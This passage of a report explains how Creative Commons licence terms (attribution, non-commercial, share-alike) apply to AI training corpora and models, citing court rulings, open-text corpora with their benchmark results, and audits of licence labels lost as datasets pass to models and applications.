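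A developer can also publish the credits alongside the model, as Stability AI does for Stable Audio Open, which generates sounds from text descriptions. In *Stable Audio Open*, Evans, Parker and colleagues (2024) describe training it on 486,492 recordings from Freesound and the Free Music Archive. Of these, 271,231 are under CC0, 203,807 under CC BY and 11,454 under Sampling+, an older Creative Commons licence that also requires credit. The model's download page, Stability AI's *Stable Audio Open 1.0*, links to a page crediting all the recordings, including the CC0 ones, which don't require credit.

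Stability AI may not have been required to do any of this. Evans and colleagues listened to the generated sounds that were closest to a training recording and found no copies, although some well-defined sounds, such as a storm, were similar. If the model contains none of the recordings, publishing it does not Share them, so the credit condition does not apply. But a listening test on selected outputs can't rule out memorisation, so the list is a sensible precaution.

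The list credits only audio, so it leaves out the web text that other researchers had used to train T5, the model's text component. *Stable Audio 3* (2026) uses the same Freesound recordings and refers readers to the same page. Compiling the list was feasible because Freesound records a licence and an uploader for each clip, which a web crawl does not.

Credit is easiest when a chatbot retrieves a page to answer a question. In that case, Creative Commons considers it ideal to link to the source of the particular answer. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of research on the origins of training data, calls this "provenance-preserving", because the document used can be identified. The link may cover only part of the answer, however, because the model can add things it learned in training.

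Per-file records are the most useful of these methods, because a publisher can produce a list of credits from them at any time. They take much less work to make while collecting the texts than afterwards.

### What tracing tools can show

A developer who kept no such records might try to trace the output to its author instead. The best-known tool for this is OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data of its OLMo models. The tool compares an answer with all 4.6 trillion tokens of that data (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025). It finds the longest word sequences within a sentence that also appear verbatim in the training text and keeps the rarest, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. It then shows up to ten documents for each sequence. Tracing a typical answer takes about 4.5 seconds.

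If a chatbot recites a sentence from a CC BY article, OLMoTrace can often give the user the article's web address. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents it shows as citations or as causes of the answer. In one of their examples, the model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and OLMoTrace showed ten documents containing those words. The sentence states a fact in plain language, so probably nobody is owed credit for it.

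If a phrase appears in more than ten documents, OLMoTrace picks ten at random, so it can leave out the source that should be credited. If 500 websites have copied a sentence from Wikipedia, the chance that Wikipedia's own page is among the ten is about 2%. Most of the sequences Liu and colleagues found appear in no more than ten documents, but models are most likely to memorise the passages that occur most often.

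Exact matching also fails if the model changes a few words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that finds candidate sources for generated code, even when variables have been renamed. It first searches for the 100 most similar snippets and then compares their exact fingerprints. The test used a pool of 100,000 snippets and replaced some recurring names in the queries with random strings. The tool did about as well as a standard plagiarism detector on 30-token fragments and up to 5.4% better on fragments of 60 tokens or more. A match does not show that the model memorised the source. The study left out heavily rewritten code because it may draw on many sources.

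Both tools need access to the training data, which most commercial developers keep secret.

Other tools estimate influence, meaning how much a training document affected an output. Calculating this exactly is infeasible for large models, so *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) searches for training text similar to the output and calls the result a proxy. *DebugLM* (2026) notes that such estimates become unstable when a model goes through several stages of training, as modern chatbots do. The results can also depend on the method, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. *DataDignity* (2026) presents its scores as evidence for a human reviewer, not as proof of legal responsibility.

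A Creative Commons licence requires credit for protected expression that somebody Shares, so even a perfect influence score would be the wrong test of whether credit is due. If a chatbot recites a CC BY paragraph that 500 websites have copied, the author is owed credit. Yet each copy has very little influence, because removing it from the training data would change almost nothing. The model may also have learned a date from a single article, but nobody owes credit for a date.

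The University of Aberdeen's *Creative Commons Licenses and GenAI* says it is hard to see how a language model could comply with the attribution (BY) condition, because any sentence it writes results from training on hundreds of thousands of works. It adds that a sentence may not need credit if it copies no specific phrase. That seems right, and it removes most of the difficulty of complying.

### What counts as non-commercial

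Under the licences, a use is non-commercial if it is not primarily aimed at commercial gain or payment, whoever the user is. According to Creative Commons' *NonCommercial interpretation*, the definition includes "primarily" because no activity is completely disconnected from commerce.

The amount of NC material makes no difference. Creative Commons gives the example of a publisher selling a book of essays, which can't include an NC essay even if that essay is a small part of the book. By the same reasoning, a company that needs permission to copy its training texts can't include a handful of NC articles, even if the other million are CC BY.

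Corpus publishers sometimes add an explanation of the non-commercial (NC) term, such as "academic research only". According to Creative Commons, these explanations never become part of the licence. A company that used such a corpus for a non-commercial purpose would be within the licence, though it might be breaking a separate contract if it had accepted one.

### Court rulings on the term

Two German courts interpreted NC differently in a case about the same photograph. Deutschlandradio, a public broadcaster, had used a CC BY-NC photograph on its website to illustrate a programme. In March 2014 the Cologne District Court equated non-commercial use with private use (Raab, 2014). Under that reading, a university could hardly publish anything under an NC licence. In October 2014 the Cologne Court of Appeal decided that the broadcaster's use was not commercial (Raab, 2015). Deutschlandradio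 still lost because it had cropped the picture and cut off the photographer's name.

The leading American cases concern companies paid to make copies for non-commercial users. Great Minds, a non-profit, sold its maths curriculum in print and offered it online under CC BY-NC-SA 4.0. School districts paid FedEx to copy the online version, and Great Minds sued FedEx for copying it at a profit. In *Great Minds v. FedEx Office & Print Services, Inc* (2018), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled for FedEx. FedEx conceded that its service was commercial and that it would have breached the licence if it had been a licensee. The court held that FedEx was only the districts' agent, so the relevant purpose was the districts' non-commercial one. The Ninth Circuit reached the same result in a case against Office Depot, which had allegedly marketed its copying service to schools for this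 purpose (Advertising Law Updates' *Creative Interpretations of a Creative Commons License*).

The FedEx reasoning should apply fairly well to training. A university that may use NC texts for research can presumably rent computers from a cloud company or pay a firm to label the data. By the same reasoning, if a company pays a university to train a model on NC texts and hand it over, a court could treat the university as the company's agent and look at the company's purpose. That would address the concern in the Aberdeen guidance that universities or non-profits may carry out some stages of a commercial model's development.

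The rulings don't help with the harder question of whether selling a trained model is a use of the texts at all, because the schools and the broadcaster were using the works themselves.

### Does the limit follow the model?

Creative Commons' cautious advice treats the NC term as covering every stage, so nobody could sell a model trained on NC texts, whoever trained it. The counterargument relies on section 8(a) of the licence, reproduced in SPDX's *Creative Commons Attribution Non Commercial 4.0 International*, under which the licence does not restrict any use that needs no permission. If a model contains no protected expression from those texts, the NC term does not apply to running or selling it.

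An older guide, Creative Commons' *Content mining*, fits this argument better than the cautious advice does. Its questions, in order, are whether the mining needs permission, whether it is primarily commercial, and whether any output is an adaptation. It gives an analysis based on the findings as an example of an output that is not an adaptation.

This argument applies only to the finished model and does not excuse the earlier copying. If the organisation that trained the model also sells it, the sale is good evidence that the copying had a commercial purpose. The two readings therefore give much the same answer when one company both trains and sells the model, and differ most when one organisation trains it and another sells it.

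The table assumes a corpus of essays under CC BY-NC 4.0, in a country where no copyright exception covers the copying.

| Developer | Copying the essays | Using a model with no protected text | Cautious reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| University trains a model and publishes it free | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Company trains a model for internal research | Usually not permitted | Permitted | Usually not permitted |
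| Company sells a product built on the university's model | Makes no copies | Permitted | Not permitted |
| Non-profit trains a model and sells access | Not permitted if it planned to sell | Permitted | Not permitted |

The university is safe even if its model has memorised some passages, as long as it gives credit for them. But it can't authorise commercial use of those passages by releasing the model under a permissive software licence.

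The non-commercial term applies from the first copy of the corpus, so a company doing internal research cannot avoid it by keeping the model in-house. Most corporate research aims to improve products, which is a commercial advantage. A company team that trained a model only to check a published scientific claim, and released its findings publicly, could reasonably argue that its purpose was non-commercial.

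The company that builds on the university's model is in the most uncertain position. It never copied the essays, so it infringes only if the model contains some of them, which the company can't easily find out. If the model has memorised passages, downloading its weights for a commercial product copies those passages outside the licence. The company also has to check the model's own licence, which can be stricter than the licence on its training data, as with Facebook's VoxPopuli models.

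The non-profit's legal status does not exempt it from the non-commercial term. If it charges a subscription to pay its staff, it is seeking monetary compensation, although it could argue that a small fee to cover computing costs does not make compensation its primary purpose. If it trained the model for research and began charging two years later, the original copying was probably within the licence, and charging for the model is a problem only if the model contains protected text. But it would need new permission to train a second model on the essays for paying subscribers.

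## How are sources under different licences combined?

Developers usually train on texts under several licences. Two licences are compatible if someone can publish an adaptation that combines works under each of them on terms that satisfy both. A publisher who only collects works doesn't need compatible licences, because each work in a collection keeps its own licence.

### One corpus, four sets of terms

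Suppose a university lab builds a corpus of plain text from news articles under CC BY-ND, parliamentary debates that copyright does not protect, encyclopedia articles under CC BY-SA, and lecture transcripts under CC BY-NC. All the licences are version 4.0.

The lab may publish everything in one archive if it gives credit, leaves the news articles unaltered and has no commercial purpose. The clearest arrangement is one folder per source, each with its own licence notice. A company that wants to sell the archive has to delete the lectures but can keep the other three folders. In the EU, the lab should collect the news articles itself, because the database right could stop it from publishing an archive that includes a ready-made CC BY-ND database.

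The lab can't label the whole archive CC BY-NC-ND, which combines the strictest terms, because CC BY-SA forbids the lab to add restrictions on selling or translating the encyclopedia articles.

Blending the texts is much harder than collecting them. Suppose the lab uses a language model to write an article about a flood-protection law that closely follows the wording of a debate, an encyclopedia entry, a lecture and a news report. The lab may do this privately with all four sources because its purpose is non-commercial, but whether it may publish the article depends on which sources it used.

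| Sources of the blended article | May the lab publish it? | Licence on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Debate and encyclopedia entry | Yes | CC BY-SA |
| Debate and lecture | Yes, non-commercially | CC BY-NC, for example |
| Encyclopedia entry and lecture | No | None satisfies both |
| News report and any other source | No | ND does not allow anyone to publish an adaptation |

If a lab blends a CC BY-SA encyclopedia entry with a lecture that is not licensed for commercial use, the licences conflict. CC BY-SA requires the lab to let everyone use the blended article commercially, which the lecturer has not permitted. The lab could ask the lecturer for permission or take only facts from the lecture.

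### When two share-alike licences collide

Two different share-alike licences can be impossible to satisfy together, because each requires adaptations to be released under its own terms. If the lectures were under CC BY-NC-SA, the lab would have to publish the blended article under CC BY-SA, which allows commercial use, and also under CC BY-NC-SA, which prohibits it.

Two licences with nearly the same aims can conflict too. The GNU Free Documentation License (GFDL), which Wikipedia first used, allows commercial use and requires share-alike, as CC BY-SA does, but each requires adaptations to be released under its own terms. Someone who blends a textbook chapter under the GFDL with a Stack Exchange answer under CC BY-SA can't publish the result without permission from one of the authors. The GFDL clause that let wikis switch to CC BY-SA expired in August 2009.

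Such conflicts can sometimes be avoided. Creative Commons lets adapters move to a later version of the same licence, so a blend of a Stack Exchange post from 2015 (version 3.0) and one from 2022 (version 4.0) can be released under 4.0, though not under 3.0. Creative Commons has also approved two outside licences as compatible with CC BY-SA 4.0, the Free Art License and version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), a software licence. CC BY-SA text can go into a GPL work, but GPL material can't go into a CC BY-SA one. Creative Commons has approved no outside licences for CC BY-NC-SA.

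Compatibility can also depend on the version. Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025), in *The German Commons*, label EU documents with the European Union Public Licence, a share-alike licence written mainly for software, and note that it is compatible with CC BY-SA 3.0. Their corpus also contains Wikipedia articles under CC BY-SA 4.0. Adaptations of 4.0 material cannot be released under 3.0, so that compatibility may not help someone who wants to blend the Wikipedia articles with the EU documents.

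### Two ways to label a mixture

A publisher can keep track of mixed licences by storing each source dataset separately. *EEGDash Corpus* (Shahi, Aristimunha and Delorme, 2026) combines 77 public datasets of EEG, the electrical activity that electrodes on the scalp pick up, and stores them in 632 units called buckets. Each bucket contains recordings from only one dataset and is labelled with that dataset's source and licence, so users can select buckets by licence.

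Of the 77 datasets, 52 are under CC0, 11 under CC BY, 12 under CC BY-SA, one under the GPL and one under CC BY-NC. Leaving out the last two avoids the GPL and non-commercial terms and keeps 98.7% of the recording hours. Users must accept the terms of the source datasets before downloading anything.

Shahi and colleagues left out six datasets with ND terms and two for which they found no explicit licence to redistribute. Leaving out the ND datasets was prudent because the team filtered and resampled every recording before publishing it, though it is doubtful whether copyright protects a raw EEG recording at all.

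In *Open-fMIND*, Barbano, Marraffini and Wassermann (2026) processed fMRI brain scans of 11,379 people from 322 studies on OpenNeuro, a public archive. Each study's scans keep their original licence, which is listed in a separate table with one row per study. The download files group scans by type of task and by the brain map used to process them, so one file can contain scans under several licences. To avoid the single CC BY-NC study, a user has to look up its scans in the index and skip them.

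Thirty of the studies state no licence. Barbano and colleagues treat them as CC0 because of the terms under which researchers upload data to OpenNeuro, and promise to remove any dataset if its authors ask. Those terms are better evidence than a label that a stranger added later, because the uploaders accepted them. But the assumption depends on what the terms said when each study went online, and on whether the uploader had the right to accept them. The same assumption would be much riskier for newspaper articles, which people often upload without owning the rights.

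### Which licences open text corpora admit

Makers of large text corpora usually avoid these problems by deciding in advance which licences to accept. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) describes an eight-terabyte English corpus from 30 sources. The corpus follows the Open Definition, so it includes public-domain text and text under CC BY, CC BY-SA and open software licences, but excludes NC and ND material. Gienapp and colleagues apply the same definition to German text. Danish Dynaword also includes share-alike text, as does the much larger multilingual *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov et al., 2025).

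GPT-NL, the publicly funded Dutch language-model project, excludes share-alike text. Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPT-NL Public Corpus* that a model might be a derivative work of its training text, because training transforms the text into weights and models memorise parts of it. The project might then have to release the model under CC BY-SA, which could be undesirable for a commercial product.

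The rule is probably stricter than the law requires. But if GPT-NL's assumption were right, share-alike corpora would have a serious problem. For example, the Common Pile accepts textbook chapters under the GFDL and Stack Exchange posts under CC BY-SA, and a model that counted as an adaptation of both could not be published under any licence without further permission.

Excluding share-alike text removes a much larger share of some corpora than others. The German Commons would lose about 5% of its tokens, not counting sources with mixed licences. In the training mixture that Kandpal and colleagues made from the Common Pile, Wikimedia projects and Stack Exchange alone account for 22%. GPT-NL replaced Dutch Wikipedia with 1.3 billion tokens made from Wikidata, a database of facts under CC0. Scripts turned the facts into Dutch sentences, and a language model reworded them. Van Oort and colleagues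 acknowledge that the result reads less well than human writing.

The table compares the amount of text in the five corpora. The Common Pile figures are for its filtered version, and the GPT-NL figures cover only the Dutch text.

| Corpus | Size | Creative Commons terms accepted | News | Parliamentary text | Wikis and Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | 7.6 TB; 1.8 TB after filtering | CC0, BY, BY-SA | Under 0.02% | 0.5% | 8.7% |
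| German Commons | 154.6 billion tokens | CC0, BY, BY-SA | 47%, nearly all historical | 2.3%, with other political texts | 3.0% |
| GPT-NL | 36.4 billion tokens | CC0, BY | No separate news source | 3.7% | None |
| Common Corpus | 2.0 trillion tokens | CC0, BY, BY-SA | Mostly old periodicals | EU and US legal and administrative texts | Wikipedia, Wikisource, Stack Exchange |
| Danish Dynaword | 4.8 billion tokens | CC0, BY, BY-SA | 1.3% | 11.5% | 2.8% |

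The German news figure is misleading for anyone who wants a model to know about current events. Nearly all of that text comes from digitised public domain newspapers, and the largest source covers 1671 to 1994. Kandpal and colleagues collected recent journalism from 20 outlets that use CC BY or CC BY-SA, including Global Voices, and kept about 127,000 articles after filtering.

GPT-NL obtained about 25 billion Dutch tokens through agreements with Dutch news publishers and other partners. The project uses this text for training but does not publish it. The public corpus has another 36.4 billion Dutch tokens, so the unpublished text makes up roughly 40% of the Dutch total.

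Parliamentary text is much easier to include. GPT-NL also has 14.1 billion tokens of municipal council documents, ten times as many as it has from the Dutch parliament.

### How much proof of a licence is enough

Corpus builders also differ in how much evidence of a licence they require. Kandpal and colleagues rejected YouTube-Commons, a collection of transcripts from about two million videos marked CC BY, because they weren't confident that the people who marked the videos owned them. Instead they hand-picked more than 2,000 channels that publish original material and transcribed over 470,000 hours of it.

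Gienapp and colleagues accepted YouTube-Commons, which supplies 9% of the German Commons. They trust the licences given by established providers but acknowledge that some may be wrong. GPT-NL machine-translated English and Spanish transcripts from the same collection, and these make up 17% of its Dutch text. GPT-NL also uses scientific papers from OpenAlex, a catalogue that Kandpal and colleagues rejected because its licence information is unreliable. GPT-NL has the strictest list of licences but accepts sources that Kandpal and colleagues considered too doubtful for the Common Pile.

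Web pages need the most checking, because a Creative Commons notice may apply only to a photograph or an icon. Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for pages with CC BY, CC BY-SA or CC0 notices, then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and found that only 537 had licensed all their text. GPT-NL started from about 2.8 billion tokens of Dutch web pages with Creative Commons notices of any kind. It was left with 37 million words after keeping only pages under CC0, CC BY or a public domain mark, requiring the notice to be in the page's header or footer, and checking the largest sites by hand.

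Corpus makers disagree about which licence applies to similar material. Gienapp and colleagues label EU documents as share-alike under the EU's software licence, Danish Dynaword labels them CC BY-SA 4.0, and GPT-NL accepts them as permissively licensed. CC BY 4.0 is the European Commission's default for its own content, so GPT-NL's treatment is probably the closest to correct for Commission documents.

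Dynaword requires a traceable basis for every licence, yet Enevoldsen and colleagues list Danish Wikipedia as CC0. A company relying on that entry could publish adapted articles without the credit and share-alike terms that the articles require.

Dynaword's makers rejected the openly licensed Danish part of Common Corpus because scanning errors had made most of it unreadable.

### How well models trained on open text perform

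Kandpal and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter language models, both called Comma, on the filtered Common Pile, one for 1 trillion tokens and the other for 2 trillion. The filtered corpus contains only about 460 billion tokens, so both runs repeated some texts. In the shorter run, the researchers repeated the sources they considered best up to six times and used only a quarter of the patents, the largest source.

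They compared Comma with models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens, mostly unlicensed. Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, served as an upper reference point. The table below gives percentage scores on three tests: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene) and HumanEval (short programming tasks, with ten attempts allowed at each).

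| Model | Training tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval | Average of all 11 tests | Average without the 2 coding tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 1 trillion | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 | 54.7 | 58.9 |
| Llama 1 | 1 trillion | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 | 53.4 | 59.9 |
| MPT | 1 trillion | 30.2 | 77.6 | 27.3 | 54.3 | 59.7 |
| Comma | 2 trillion | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 | 57.4 | 60.6 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 |
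| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | 48.5 | 74.1 | 43.1 | 58.8 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 | 71.3 | 69.1 |

Each Comma model scores higher on average than the Llama model with the same training budget, but only because of the two coding tests. Without those tests, the Comma models fall one to one and a half points behind. Code is easy to find under open licences and made up 13% of Comma's training mixture.

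Comma's weakest result is on HellaSwag. Kandpal and colleagues cite research showing that models do better on this test when trained on text such as personal blogs, tutorials, and writing about hobbies and sports, which the Common Pile has little of. People who write about their hobbies rarely add a licence to their posts. More text from parliaments and patent offices would probably not close that gap.

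### What the comparisons do not control for

The Llama models and Comma differ in much more than their data. The models Comma competes with came out in 2023 and 2024, so Comma's developers could draw on later knowledge about training. For example, they finished with a short phase on only their best sources and then averaged ten saved versions of the model. The similar scores therefore don't measure how much the restriction to open text reduced Comma's performance.

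The developers also chose the training mixture partly by training a small model on each large source, testing it on seven benchmarks and giving more weight to sources whose models scored well. The final comparison includes all seven benchmarks, which probably inflates Comma's scores, though it is hard to say by how much.

Comma's lead of 0.4 points over MPT could easily be chance, since three runs at 1 trillion tokens with slightly different settings averaged 53.5, 53.6 and 53.8.

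Kandpal and colleagues isolated the effect of the data much better in a smaller experiment. They trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora and averaged the scores on the seven benchmarks.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| FineWeb (filtered web text) | 43.7 |
| OSCAR (lightly filtered web text) | 40.9 |
| Common Pile mixture | 40.8 |
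| The Pile (older mixed corpus) | 39.6 |
| Common Corpus | 37.6 |
| Open License Corpus | 37.3 |
| KL3M (mostly government documents) | 36.2 |

By this measure, restricting a corpus to open text lowered the score by about three points relative to the best unlicensed web corpus, but not relative to a lightly filtered one. The Common Pile mixture includes datasets made for tasks like those in the tests, but it still scored 40.0 without them. The result for Common Corpus is less informative because that corpus is multilingual and all the tests were in English. KL3M rejects share-alike text and scored lowest, but it differs from the others in so many ways that rejecting share-alike text can't alone explain its score.

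The experiment doesn't show what happens at a larger scale. Its models are so small that their MMLU scores of 26% to 30% are barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Training on 36 trillion tokens, as Qwen3's developer did, would mean repeating the filtered Common Pile almost 80 times. Neither experiment tested chatbots, so neither shows how well models trained on open text follow instructions.

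Other models trained only on open text are smaller still. Langlais and colleagues trained two on Common Corpus, with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters. The larger one matched Google's Gemma 3 1B on a grammar test in many languages (79.7% against 79.9%). On two tests that ask which of two sentences makes more sense, it scored 52.6% and 54.1%, while Gemma scored just over 59% on both and guessing gives 50%. Langlais and colleagues describe their models as comparable to others of their size, which seems generous given those two results. They note that Common Corpus has no data for teaching a model to follow instructions. *MixtureVitae* (2025) is meant to fill that gap with instruction and reasoning data built mostly from permissively licensed text.

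For a small language, open text may be more useful as a supplement to other training data than on its own. Enevoldsen and colleagues measured perplexity on Danish news from 2025; lower perplexity means that a model predicts text better. A 1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on the open corpus Dynaword scored 23.6. Gemma 3 of the same size, which Google had already trained on far more data, scored 9.7, and further training on Dynaword improved that to 8.9.

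Shahi and colleagues tested the effect of leaving out restricted data more directly with brain recordings, by retraining an existing model, REVE, with REVE's own code. More than 80% of the original model's training hours came from four clinical archives that forbid redistribution. The retrained version used less than a quarter of the original hours but an estimated 79% of the tokens, because the open recordings use more electrodes.

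Shahi and colleagues compared the retrained model with the original on seven tasks, scored so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 1. When they left the models' weights unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top, the retrained model averaged 0.331 and the original 0.333. When they trained all the weights further on each task, the retrained model averaged 0.273 and the original 0.301, below the original's published average of 0.325. Open recordings were therefore enough when only the classifier was trained, but probably somewhat worse when all the weights were. With only two retraining runs, the researchers could not tell whether the missing clinical data or the training schedule caused the remaining gap.

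## Do licence terms survive as material is reused?

Developers who accept only certain licences have to rely on licence labels, but these often change or disappear when people build on a corpus. Researchers call this licence drift and measure it by comparing the label on a dataset or model with the label on anything derived from it, mostly on Hugging Face and GitHub.

### Missing and wrong labels on datasets

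Early checks found that licence labels on datasets were unreliable. Chen, Yoshida and Takada (2023), in *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning*, examined 42 image datasets used by machine learning projects on GitHub. The makers of 22 had given no source for the images or had named only the internet. The researchers e-mailed 14 dataset makers and received 12 replies, which led them to reclassify four datasets from "unknown" to unavailable for commercial use.

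The best-known audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), covers 1,858 datasets that developers use for fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further for particular tasks. The researchers searched manually for the licence that each dataset's creators had given to the data itself, and compared it with the entries on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code. The sites listed no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. The manual search cut that share to about 31%, so most of the datasets with no licence listed did have one.

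A wrong licence is more likely to mislead people than a missing one. Mahari and colleagues report that the three sites labelled 16% to 29% of datasets too permissively, often because a contributor had mistaken the code's licence for the data's, as probably happened with CNN/DailyMail. These percentages treat a blank entry as more permissive than a non-commercial licence, so the underlying counts are easier to interpret. Of the 432 datasets that Mahari and colleagues classed as non-commercial or academic-only, Hugging Face showed a licence allowing commercial use for 122, no licence for 217 and some restriction for 93. The 432 include datasets containing text generated with OpenAI's models, because the researchers treated OpenAI's ban on building competing models as a non-commercial term.

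### From dataset to model to application

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), a group at Queen's University in Canada, traced licences from datasets to models to applications in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*. In April 2025 they collected the licence labels of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models from Hugging Face, and linked models to the training datasets that publishers had listed on the models' pages. To find applications, they took the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes, searched GitHub for Python files that mentioned them, and checked that the code loaded the model. This left 136,375 repositories, whose licences they identified with ScanCode, a program that recognises licence texts.

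They then sorted the labels into categories. "Permissive" covers licences that mainly ask for credit, including MIT, Apache-2.0 and CC BY. "Share-alike" covers CC BY-SA and some software licences with similar terms. The table shows how often the later work had a licence in the same category as the earlier one.

| Category of the earlier work | Dataset to model | Model to application |
|---|---|---|
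| Permissive | 82.8% | 91.9% |
| Non-commercial | 20.7% | 6.7% |
| Share-alike | 3.9% | 1.7% |

The researchers also wrote rules for deciding when two licences conflict. By those rules, 17.5% of the steps from dataset to model and 35.5% of the steps from model to application broke the earlier terms, nearly always because somebody had put a permissive licence on work that used restricted material.

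In July 2026 the same group published *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of 232,270 chains, each consisting of a dataset, a model trained on it and an application that loads the model. They found that 62.3% of the chains contained at least one link with no declared licence. For the other 87,639, they checked whether the dataset's licence category reappeared on the application. Permissive terms reappeared 95.1% of the time. Every category with heavier obligations reappeared less than 7% of the time, including share-alike terms, which reappeared in 739 of 15,678 cases (4.7%). Most of the losses happened between dataset and model.

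The 2026 results don't independently confirm those of 2025, because the same five researchers used much the same evidence: training data listed on Hugging Face, code searches on GitHub, and ScanCode. But the 2025 audit treats each step separately, while the 2026 study counts whole chains, leaves chains with unknown licences out of the survival rates, and merges the non-commercial and no-derivatives licences into one category. Counting chains also gives popular datasets a lot of weight. One Wikipedia dataset starts 4,849 chains, which would be about three in ten of the share-alike total.

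Both audits can trace a dataset to a model only if the model's publisher listed it, and only about 7% of models on Hugging Face list any training data. Nobody knows whether publishers who list training data are more careful about licences than other publishers.

### Permissive labels without the licence text

MIT, Apache-2.0 and BSD licences require anyone who redistributes the work to keep the licence text and the copyright notice. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (February 2026), Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues found that the full licence text was already missing from 979 of 1,015 datasets labelled with one of these licences (96.5%). It was also missing from 95.8% of 4,077 models, but from only about 8% of 16,408 applications. The likely reason for the difference is that programmers on GitHub customarily add a licence file, while people on Hugging Face usually just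 fill in a licence field on the page.

The researchers found 58 links to models from the few datasets that had both the text and a notice. The model's publisher had kept the dataset's notice in 16 of them (27.59%), but with so few links, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 18% to 40%. The rate for the step from model to application is more certain because it covers 2,104 cases, and notices were kept in 121 of them (5.75%).

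These numbers don't apply to Creative Commons works, which the study left out. The 4.0 licences allow a link in place of the full licence text. Even under MIT, a missing licence text isn't necessarily a breach, because copyright owners don't need a licence for their own work. The practical harm of a missing text is that users have no notice to copy.

### How a term gets lost

Suppose a lab publishes a corpus of Wikipedia paragraphs under CC BY-SA 4.0 and names the licence in its paper, but leaves the licence field on Hugging Face empty. Anyone who filters datasets by licence will either miss the corpus or find it with no terms attached. Most datasets on Hugging Face (74.7%) have no recognisable licence tag, according to another audit quoted by Jewitt and colleagues.

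A corpus's licence label can change when someone converts it to a more convenient file format and uploads it again. The uploader might choose MIT, perhaps because the conversion script was under MIT. People can put an MIT label on any dataset, even one they have no right to license. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under an MIT label until a Danish rights holders' group forced its withdrawal in 2023.

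Next, a compiler merges the copy with 50 other datasets and chooses one licence for the whole collection. Mahari and colleagues found that compilers often replace share-alike terms with looser or stricter ones. *Messier* (2026), a collection of test results for AI agents, avoids this by leaving each source under its original terms and applying the MIT licence only to what it adds. If a source's terms are unclear, it sends users to the original publisher instead of republishing the content.

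If a company trains a model on the merged collection and releases it under Apache-2.0, users have to open the collection's own page to see its licence, even if the model's page lists the collection. Few people do, and those who do will find the compiler's label. For example, the sentence-comparison model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which 1,656 applications on GitHub use, has an Apache-2.0 label and lists 21 training datasets, of which three are share-alike and nine have no declared licence.

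A release can also inherit restrictions from two sources at once. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a Central Kurdish speech release that inherited a non-commercial term from the model its makers started with and a no-derivatives term from the audiobooks they used. Neither the model's page nor the dataset's page mentions these terms, and the dataset's page lists voice cloning among the intended uses.

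Licence terms can be lost or changed when developers modify a model. In *AI Supply Chain Galaxy*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined 908,449 models on Hugging Face that derive from other models or have descendants of their own. The licence was missing from 56.67% of adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how an existing model behaves, compared with 4.49% of the models they extended. Developers who fine-tuned a model left out the licence less often, but in 8.05% of cases they replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. Han and colleagues suspect that people who have put money and private data into fine-tuning come to think of the result as entirely their own.

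By the time a programmer builds an application on the model, nothing on the model's page refers to Wikipedia. The share-alike licence still applies to the Wikipedia paragraphs, but users can no longer find out about it.

### Does a changed label breach the licence?

These audits compare licence labels, and a changed label breaches a Creative Commons licence only if the model or application needed that licence's permission. The researchers mostly acknowledge this. In the February 2026 study, Jewitt and colleagues say they don't determine whether a particular dataset licence binds a particular model, and Han and colleagues present their results as indications of risk.

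The objection is strongest for the step from dataset to model, since share-alike terms probably don't reach most models. Only 3.9% of share-alike datasets led to a share-alike model, but we can't infer from this how many developers broke a licence, and it could be a handful. The same is true of the finding that 27.59% of links kept the dataset's notice.

The 35.5% figure has a different weakness. The researchers found applications by looking for code that loads a model by its Hugging Face name, so in most cases the application's repository probably contains no copy of the model. A programmer who puts such code under MIT is licensing only the code. Users who run it download the model separately, on its publisher's terms.

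Most of the conflicts behind the 35.5% figure also don't involve Creative Commons licences. In 84.9% of the conflicts that Jewitt and colleagues counted at this step, the model had a licence written specially for AI, such as Meta's Llama licence, and the application had a permissive one. Non-commercial and share-alike models account for about 14,000 of the conflicts, or roughly 4% of all 362,424 steps. The total depends heavily on the compatibility rules used. For the same links, the European Commission's rules gave 3.2%, and a set of rules from an earlier study gave 1.1%. Jewitt and colleagues argue, reasonably, that those rules overlook the special terms in AI licences, but this confirms that the 35.5% is mostly about those licences.

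The contrast between 95.1% and under 7% would look much the same if application developers never thought about the datasets. In the 2025 audit, about nine in ten repository licences were permissive and only 0.5% were share-alike. A developer who uses MIT out of habit will "preserve" a permissive dataset licence and "drop" a share-alike one. The permissive category also includes CC BY, so a model trained on a CC BY corpus and released under Apache-2.0 counts as preserving the licence even if nobody credited the authors.

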